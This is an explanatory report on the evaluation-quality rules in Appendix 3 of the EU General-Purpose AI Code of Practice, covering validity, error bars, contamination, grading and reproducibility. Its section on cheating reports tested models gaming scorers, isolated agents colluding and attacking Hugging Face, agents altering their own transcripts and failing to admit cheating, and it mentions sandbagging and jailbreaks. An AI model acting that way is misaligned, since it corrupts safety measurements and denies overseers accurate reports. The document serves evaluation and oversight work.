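# Evaluation quality criteria in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

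## The Code of Practice and its rules on model evaluation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and place them on the European Union market. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as one way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the Safety and Security Chapter is only for the few providers of the most advanced models.

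Those providers have to test their models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter sets standards for the quality of the tests, most of them in Appendix 3, but does not list which tests to run or set a score that a model must stay under.

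### Which models, and what the law asks for

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has been taking effect in phases, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many kinds of product. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples.

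Systemic risk is a narrower idea. The definition printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. In practice, the extra duties begin when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to, as PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in July 2025. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from these duties,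 because the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 55(1) adds four duties to those that all general-purpose providers have. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and evaluate the model. Point (a), which covers evaluation, requires them to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It also requires them to find and reduce systemic risks by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

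That leaves many questions open, such as who does the testing, how long they get and what makes a result trustworthy. "Standardised" and "state of the art" also conflict somewhat, because a test method needs time to become a standard, and by then the best testers may have moved on to something else. The Code seems to favour the newer methods. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, which in the Code means the forefront of the field and beyond accepted best practice. The word "standardised" does not appear in the measure on evaluations or in Appendix 3.

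### What signing the Code does

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show compliance, which differ in legal weight. A provider that meets a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request) is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither must present "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess.

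The Code belongs to the second of these. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that it meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, has also confirmed the Code as adequate. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, notes that the opinion leaves the Code open to later monitoring and adaptation.

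Adequacy is still weaker than a presumption of conformity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the chapter's first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory, meaning a provider that has signed the Code and relies on it, could therefore carry out every measure and in principle still face a finding that its evaluations fell short of Article 55. The Code is good evidence about whether a provider has met its duty under the Act, but the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) is not bound by it.

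The main benefit of signing is a different kind of supervision. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring their adherence to the Code. When it sets a fine under Article 101, it may also treat commitments the provider has implemented as a mitigating factor. Providers that do not sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

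The gap analysis makes Appendix 3 the natural standard for judging evaluation quality, even for a company that refused to sign the Code. Such a company can argue that its own approach is as good, but it will probably have to show this for each point in the appendix.

Signatories may also withdraw at any time, and when the text changes, each decides whether to sign the new version. Early on, the Commission said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a breach and would regard signatories still catching up as acting in good faith.

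The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with a one-year grace period before enforcement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. After the grace period ended, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

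### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

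The evaluation rules bind fewer companies than the public list of signatories suggests. In practice, they apply to the handful of signatories that train models at the largest scale. According to the European Commission, signing the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, and the list does not show which of the smaller firms signed it.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. It announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, PPC Land reported. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, so DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same duty under Article 55 as OpenAI or Google.

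### From the risks to Appendix 3

The chapter has ten commitments, each with its own measures. Testing is part of a four-step process in which signatories identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

For the first step, signatories search for risks across five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Their list may come to include anything from major accidents to concentration of power. Four risks are on it whatever the search turns up:

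- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, above all where a model makes the weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

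These risks require measuring different things. For weapons and cyberattacks, the main question is what the model can help someone with bad intentions do. Loss of control also depends on what the model tends to do without being asked. Manipulation depends on how the model affects people, often over a long conversation. Samwald and colleagues accept in their glossary that the way to demonstrate validity will vary by risk and method, which is one reason a single prescribed test would have been hard to write.

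The second step, analysis, has five elements. Signatories gather information that is not specific to the model (literature, incident records, expert interviews), evaluate the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations to cover the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it is inclined to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) and its effects, in all modalities relevant to the risk, such as text or images.

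Signatories choose their evaluation methods, but some of the testing must be open-ended so that it can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The measure's examples of methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (attacks by testers acting as adversaries), simulations, human uplift studies (comparisons of how well people manage a task with and without the model), and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it).

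Measure 3.2 then refers signatories to Appendix 3 for the standards, which come in five parts:

1. Rigour (3.1). Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result is accurate for the test setting, it is a sound guide to behaviour outside the test, and other people can get it again.
2. Elicitation (3.2). Testers must work to bring out the full abilities that a model can likely reach, and must minimise the risk that it deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose.
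3. Testing of safety mitigations (3.3).
4. Teams and resources (3.4). Testers need expertise, access to the model, information, time, computing power and engineering support.
5. External evaluators (3.5). Qualified testers who are independent of the provider must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions.

Under the third part, how broadly and deeply a signatory must test a safeguard depends on how far its decision to release the model rests on that safeguard. For example, a provider may justify releasing a model that can give real help with a pathogen by pointing to a filter that blocks such requests. The safety argument then depends mostly on the filter, so the provider has to test it thoroughly, including against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and against attackers who retrain the model to remove its restrictions. If the underlying model is too weak to help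 anyone, the filter hardly matters and a light check is enough. In either case, Samwald and colleagues have signatories consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

The scale depends on accurate tests of the underlying model. A provider that underestimates the model will also underestimate how thoroughly it needs to test the safeguards.

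### Full assessments and lighter-touch tests

Appendix 3 applies only to the evaluations that a signatory runs as part of the full four-step assessment. Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out this assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They repeat it when they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models. They do not have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a six-monthly update may rely partly on old evaluations.

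Between full assessments, signatories run what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated test suites, and these "need not adhere to Appendix 3". Each signatory chooses the trigger points for these evaluations, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or a widening of user access. It justifies its choices in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk.

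Lighter-touch tests during training are sensible because a developer may want to check a model dozens of times, and could hardly put together a multi-disciplinary team with weeks of working time for each check. But these tests also help to decide when more thorough ones happen, because a worrying result is one of the things that should lead a signatory to assess more deeply or begin a full assessment. A lighter-touch test that misses a jump in ability can therefore delay the more thorough test that would have caught it.

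A provider can delay the full assessment of a model it plans to release only until the launch, because the assessment must come first. Signatories may proceed with development or use only if they have found the risks acceptable, and Samwald and colleagues count a signatory's own use as use of the model. But the only fixed date for a full assessment is the placing on the market, which doesn't happen for a model used only inside the company. It therefore seems possible that the evidence about a powerful in-house model will come from tests outside Appendix 3 for a long time.

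### Regulating the quality of tests

Appendix 3 in effect requires that whatever evaluations providers run be valid, rather than specifying their content, such as which benchmark to run and what score the model must stay below.

An official could check compliance with the content rule by looking at one number. But in tests for dangerous abilities a low score is the good result, and a tester can get one regardless of how safe the model is by writing poor prompts, withholding tools, cutting the run short or leaving a software bug unfixed. A pass mark on its own would therefore reward bad testing, and it would go out of date as models and test methods improved. A quality rule avoids both problems, but somebody has to judge whether an evaluation was valid, which takes expertise and a good deal of information about how the provider ran it.

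Signatories set their own risk thresholds under the Code. For each of the four specified risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the chance that their tests did not reveal the model's full capabilities.

Appendix 2 comes closest to setting a common pass mark, but the mark is relative to another model. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, it knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have been through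 a full assessment with an acceptable result, and the provider must know it well. If these conditions are met, the provider may do without external evaluators for that risk. The provider still chooses the benchmarks, but they must be state of the art and run under Measure 3.2.

### How the text took shape

The Commission appointed the chairs and vice-chairs about nine months before the Code was published, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. More than 1,400 stakeholders from industry, academia, civil society and rights-holders took part, according to Verfassungsblog.

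In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the chairs revised the commitments and measures in response to comments on the second draft. That draft had sixteen commitments specifically for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final Safety and Security chapter has ten.

The chairs also dropped key performance indicators from the third draft. These are metrics an outsider could use to score how well a signatory carries out a measure. The chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final version.

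The final text reflects that exchange. Most of its firm numbers are in the reporting duties. For example, the Model Report, the document on a model's risks and safeguards that signatories send to the AI Office, must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The numbers in Appendix 3 are less strict. Twenty business days is an example of an appropriate period for an evaluation, and three years of relevant work experience is one "indicative" qualification among several. A signatory that gives its testers twelve days would not automatically break the Code, but it would have to explain why that was enough.

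The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a legal text, give the drafters' reasons for open standards in general, though not for dropping the indicators in particular. Samwald and colleagues write there that finding the most effective methods for understanding these models "remains an evolving challenge". They want signatories to interpret the rules according to their purpose, because the technology changes quickly, and they want providers to get credit for reaching equal or better safety by more efficient means. Fixed indicators would interfere with these aims, but by dropping them the drafters gave up a definite standard that the AI Office could have held providers to.

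Many of the complaints on record came from companies that objected to the burden. The Code was due in May 2025 but arrived in July, weeks before the duties began to apply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported at the time that businesses were attacking the EU's digital rules as too heavy. Verfassungsblog noted that the final version did not satisfy every stakeholder. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027.

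## Internal validity and reproducibility

Internal validity and reproducibility, two of the three standards in Appendix 3.1, concern the test itself. Samwald and colleagues define internal validity as the aspect of rigour that makes results "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. They define reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can validate, reproduce or improve on them.

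An evaluation can be reproducible without being internally valid. A scoring script with a bug, for example, gives the same wrong number every time anyone runs it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, makes the more general point that a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically missing part of what it should measure. An internally valid evaluation can also become impossible to reproduce, for example once the provider switches the model off.

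Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), most of them at the research institute RAND, proposed these standards for EU evaluations while the experts were still drafting the Code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices that may promote the standards, from test design to documentation. It draws on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology.

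### How a provider may show them

Samwald and colleagues write that internal validity "may be shown by, e.g." the following:

- large enough samples, and measures of statistical significance and power;
- disclosure of the settings of the test environment;
- control of confounding variables and spurious correlations;
- keeping test data out of training;
- repeated runs under different conditions, for example with stronger prompts or weaker safeguards;
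- detailed inspection of trajectories (the full record of a model's steps during a task) and other outputs;
- protection against biased labelling, for instance by blinding the people who grade answers or reporting how often they agree;
- reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's inner workings;
- techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight;
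- disclosure of how the provider creates and manages new evaluations.

The Code's examples for reproducibility are successful peer review or reproduction by independent third parties, secure release of materials to the AI Office, and the use of publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools. The materials include adequate amounts of the test data and code, and documentation of the method, the test and computing environments, and the elicitation techniques.

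Appendix 3.1 obliges signatories to ensure internal validity and reproducibility, but the glossary only gives examples of evidence for them. How much each example matters depends on the kind of test. In a study of how much a model helps people with a task, blinding the graders matters a lot, while keeping test questions out of the training data may matter very little. A provider could also do everything the glossary lists and still have a bad evaluation because a third of its tasks were broken.

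This is awkward for a supervisor because a missing item is not in itself a breach. The practical approach is probably to ask which error each item guards against and whether the provider has guarded against it another way.

### Error bars and power

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The score then estimates the model's success rate on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lies from the true rate. For tasks graded pass or fail, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/100, which is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it runs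 from about 40% to 60%.

If the provider had set the threshold for a higher risk tier at 55%, this result could not show whether the model is above or below it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives a similar example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes to which the EU belongs. A score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be any better.

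Comparing two models takes far more tasks. Suppose an old model's true success rate is 50% and a new model's is 55%, and the provider wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% statistical power) at the usual 5% significance level. The true difference must then be about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), so the standard error can be at most 5/2.8, or 1.786 percentage points. The per-task variances of the two scores add up to 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975. Dividing this by 0.01786² gives about 1,560 tasks per model, if the samples are independent. With only 100 tasks per model, the provider would detect the difference about one time in nine.

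Pairing the tasks reduces the number needed. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the analyst uses the difference in their scores on each task instead of comparing the two averages. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, and this shared difficulty cancels out. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two scores. With a correlation of 0.5 it halves, so about 780 tasks are enough, each attempted by both models. (Miller's own worked example gives a saving of a third, which does not match the formula.) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wang that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful. Pairing requires both models' scores on every task, so a report that gives only averages is not enough.

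Low statistical power is most troublesome when a provider wants to show that there is no difference, as in the benchmark comparison behind a "similarly safe or safer" claim under Appendix 2. On a small benchmark, most pairs of models are statistically indistinguishable, so finding no difference would suit the provider but prove very little.

An equivalence test is better suited to this. The provider decides in advance how large an increase it would regard as negligible, then has to show that the confidence interval for the increase lies below that threshold. *A Calibrated Instrument* combines such tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so that any difference must be noise. But ruling out an increase of 2 points between two equally able models takes nearly 3,900 paired tasks, assuming scores around 50%, a correlation of 0.5, 80% power and a one-sided 5% level.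 Few sets of dangerous-capability tasks are likely to be that large.

The calculations so far also assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not. A reading test has several questions about each passage, and a set of hacking tasks may contain a dozen variants of one vulnerability. Miller calculated standard errors with and without a correction for such clusters. For DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times as large. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

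Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model's own randomness. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. An analyst who treats five attempts at 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks will report error bars that are too narrow.

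Published work often leaves these steps out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reported error bars can also be wrong. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Messing found in 2026 that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the 5-point standard error in the opening example were half the true figure, the correct interval would run from 30% to 70%.

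Bean and colleagues mostly covered academic benchmarks, and their method could miss tests that industry labs release without peer review. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence about signatories' own evaluations, which could be better or worse.

### Deciding on the method beforehand

The nearest thing to an agreed method is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, another abbreviation for the network that published the Canadian post. The network completed the document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document cites Appendix 3 in a footnote, and the EU is a member of the network. The Code does not make the document binding on signatories, but a provider that fell well short of it could expect to be asked why.

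The document recommends choosing the number of test items by power analysis where possible, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty. NAAIMES also describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down their planned experiments, draft the report and get both approved before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most convenient answer.

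Evaluators should also keep the data they use to improve prompts and settings separate from the data behind the final score. NAAIMES calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. This split reduces the statistical power of the final evaluation. If a provider has 100 tasks and holds back 25 for the final run, a score of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points instead of 5, so the provider has to write more tasks or accept a wider confidence interval.

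The document's main limitation is its scope. It covers automated tests, mainly of capabilities, that somebody else has already designed. It leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, propensity tests and agentic evaluations, in which the model works through a task by itself with tools. That excludes much of the evidence on cyber offence and loss of control. However, NAAIMES says that its practices also apply to many agentic evaluations, and UK AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

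### Contamination and confounders

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions or answers in a test it is given. A high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. Test designers try to prevent this with canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material so that developers can filter it out of their training data. This method depends on whether developers filter out the marked files and whether people who copy the questions also copy the string.

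Keeping test items secret is more reliable. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, as its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains. The AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators hold back part of each dataset and compare scores on the public and private parts. How much to hold back is still debated. The network points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the risk would fall substantially only if evaluators withheld a large proportion.

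An agent can also come across the answer during the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "solution contamination" and defines it as solving a task with information beyond what the designers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting they want to imitate. NIST found cases in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. Cutting off internet access helps in some cases, but not for tasks that need the internet.

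In tests for dangerous abilities, contamination generally makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But if an older reference model memorised the benchmark and the new model did not, the new model can be more capable without scoring higher, so the comparison can miss an increase in risk. In tests of safeguards, contamination makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because a filter trained on the test's jailbreaks will block those more reliably than new ones.

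Confounders are factors that change a model's score and that an analyst could mistake for ability. For example, a model may fail a biology question because it refused to answer, or outscore another model because it had better tools. NAAIMES warns that a company hosting a model can serve it in a degraded state, such as at lower numerical precision, and that aggregate results may not reveal this. It recommends first checking a few items against the developer's scores or other published results, and investigating any large discrepancy.

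### Grading

When a program cannot check the answers to a task, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. The judge's mistakes matter most when the true success rate is low, as it may be for very dangerous tasks. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the failures, the measured success rate will be about 7%. A judge that is too strict will miss successes. NAAIMES recommends checking the judge against human grades on a representative sample. The human graders should not know which model wrote an answer, because their expectations of the model could affect their grades.

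Grading an agent is harder because an agent can reach the required end state in ways the designers did not foresee. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) sets two conditions. Task validity means an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means the test records a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A hacking task lacks task validity if the agent can find the secret file without exploiting a vulnerability, and it lacks outcome validity if the scorer accepts a wrong file.

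Impossible tasks make an evaluation understate a model's capability. If 10 of 100 tasks have no solution, a model that solves 50 of the remaining 90 scores 50%, although its success rate on the working tasks is nearly 56%. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute accidentally misconfigured one of its cyber tasks, so no model could solve it. The simplest safeguard is to write and run a reference solution for each task.

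Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions into a checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it for a benchmark of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. A person verified a reproduction of the published baseline for each task. The tested agent has no access to the held-out test set, and a separate evaluation agent calculates the score with a standard program instead of the tested agent's own code. Another agent, which the team checked against human judgment, inspects every trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation. The final protocol blocks shortcuts that pilot runs exposed. The team also reports the variation between runs and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. A provider could document a dangerous-capability test in much the same way and share the sensitive parts only with the AI Office.

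### Cheating by the tested model

The glossary's examples mostly deal with mistakes by the evaluators, but in 2026 it became clear that the tested model can also corrupt the measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same software, by exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods that the task ruled out.

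METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. METR relied on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether the model was far ahead of others.

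None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. But counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a provider under the Code, the choice could decide whether a model appears to reach a higher risk tier. The provider should therefore choose the rule beforehand and report how the result changes under the other two.

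A more serious case followed in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thinks they did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

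The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they partly succeeded, always on a small scale. This undermines one of the glossary's best suggestions, which is to inspect trajectories. Inspection can only reveal what happened if the tested model can't edit the trajectories, so the logging has to run somewhere the model can't reach. METR also had over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

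Contact between agents also affects the statistics, because error bars are calculated as if runs were independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models, and found that cheating spreads by example. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A thousand agents that can read each other's work may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand isolated ones, just as ten questions about one passage provide less than ten about different passages.

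Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

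With so few scenarios, a gap of a few points between two models may not mean much, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is clearly real. Comparing two such models without accounting for cheating would partly measure their honesty. The cheating rates probably do not apply directly to tests of dangerous abilities. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats.

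Cheating is hard to detect. In UK AISI's cyber evaluations, every model checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, which weakens another of the glossary's examples, the use of reasoning traces. UK AISI uses an automated monitor tested against known cases, and it reviews transcripts by hand for its published results. It treats the monitor's rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

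*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a loophole in each task and automatically records whether the model uses it, without a human or AI judge. A provider could use such tasks to estimate how many cheats its own monitor misses, but the estimate would apply only to cheats that resemble the planted ones.

### Why evaluations are hard to repeat

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same test can give different scores. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model's chances of solving them are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as in Miller's example. If the model attempts each task once per run, the two scores will differ by more than 11 points about one time in twenty. With five attempts per task in each run, the 11-point threshold drops to about 5 points.

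In the glossary's definition, "consistent" results must therefore mean results that are consistent within some margin, and the provider is the one with the data to state that margin. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advise researchers to repeat their experiments for this reason and to describe the distribution of the results.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, does not solve the problem of varying outputs. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's servers group requests. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between tasks.

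Providers also replace model versions often, and an outside researcher cannot repeat a test on a model that is no longer available. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The same measure does not require them to keep the tested version in working order, so an official in 2030 might have a full account of a test from 2026 but no way to run it again.

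Incomplete descriptions are easier to remedy. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to report the model version, temperature, prompts and scoring method. If a language model did the scoring, they should also report its version and prompt. NAAIMES adds the version of the test code and full logs for both the tested model and the scoring model, with labels that separate trial runs from the final one. If even one of these details is missing, it can be impossible to tell whether a replication failed because the original result was wrong or because the second team did something different.

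Some of the material is itself dangerous. A test of help with biological weapons may contain detailed questions and correct answers about how to make them, and a record of successful jailbreaks shows attackers how to repeat them. The AAIMES Network recommends withholding such material from the public and sharing it with governments or other trusted bodies under controls. The public would get an account of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, possibly with some synthetic examples. The Code's option of secure release to the AI Office fits this approach. For the most hazardous tests, the AI Office may therefore be one of very few outside bodies able to attempt a replication.

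### What a supervisor can check on paper, and what needs a rerun

The AI Office could find many faults without running any evaluations if it gets the result of every attempt at every task instead of averages. It can use these results to recalculate the error bars, correct them for clusters and compare models task by task. It can ask for the dated plan to check whether the provider decided the number of tasks and the treatment of cheating before it knew the results. A reference solution shows that a task is solvable, and a sample of human grades shows how often the judge was wrong. The AI Office can also check the version numbers in the logs to confirm whether the tested model is the one the provider released.

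It is less certain that the AI Office would get all this. Signatories must be able to give it a detailed description of their evaluations on request, but the measure does not specify complete logs. A Model Report must include five random samples per evaluation, which is too few for this purpose. If 7% of transcripts contained false passages, five samples would have only about a 30% chance of including at least one of them.

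Other faults are hard to find in documents, which may look the same whether or not the fault is there, so somebody has to run the model again to find them. A contaminated model leaves a normal record of correct answers, cheating that the provider's monitor missed looks like success, and a degraded copy of the model looks like a weak model.

The AI Office has some experience of running such tests. It was one of three members of the international network that ran the agentic cybersecurity evaluations in a joint exercise in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Office could rerun a random sample of 100 of a provider's tasks, rather than the full set, and compare the new score with the provider's score on the same tasks. With one attempt at each task, a gap of much more than 11 points would be a good reason to ask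 questions.

Running the provider's code unchanged tests only reproducibility, since any fault in the tasks or scoring will be reproduced too. To test internal validity, the supervisor has to change part of the evaluation. It could write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the score drops, which would suggest contamination. It could also replace the scorer, or cut off internet access and see which successes disappear.

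## External validity: whether test results hold outside the test

Appendix 3.1 also requires external validity, because an accurate and repeatable test can still be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues define it as the aspect of rigour that makes evaluations "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment. A provider may show this, for example, by documenting the test environment, how diverse it is, and how it differs from the real-world context.

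Documenting how a test differs from real conditions does not make its results hold under those conditions. For example, a provider might test a model's hacking ability on a small, undefended network and note in its report that real networks have defenders. The note is useful, but it doesn't make the score a better guide to how the model would do against a defended network. To learn that, the provider would have to add defenders to the test or find out some other way how much they lower the score. Of the glossary's examples, only a more diverse environment changes the test itself.

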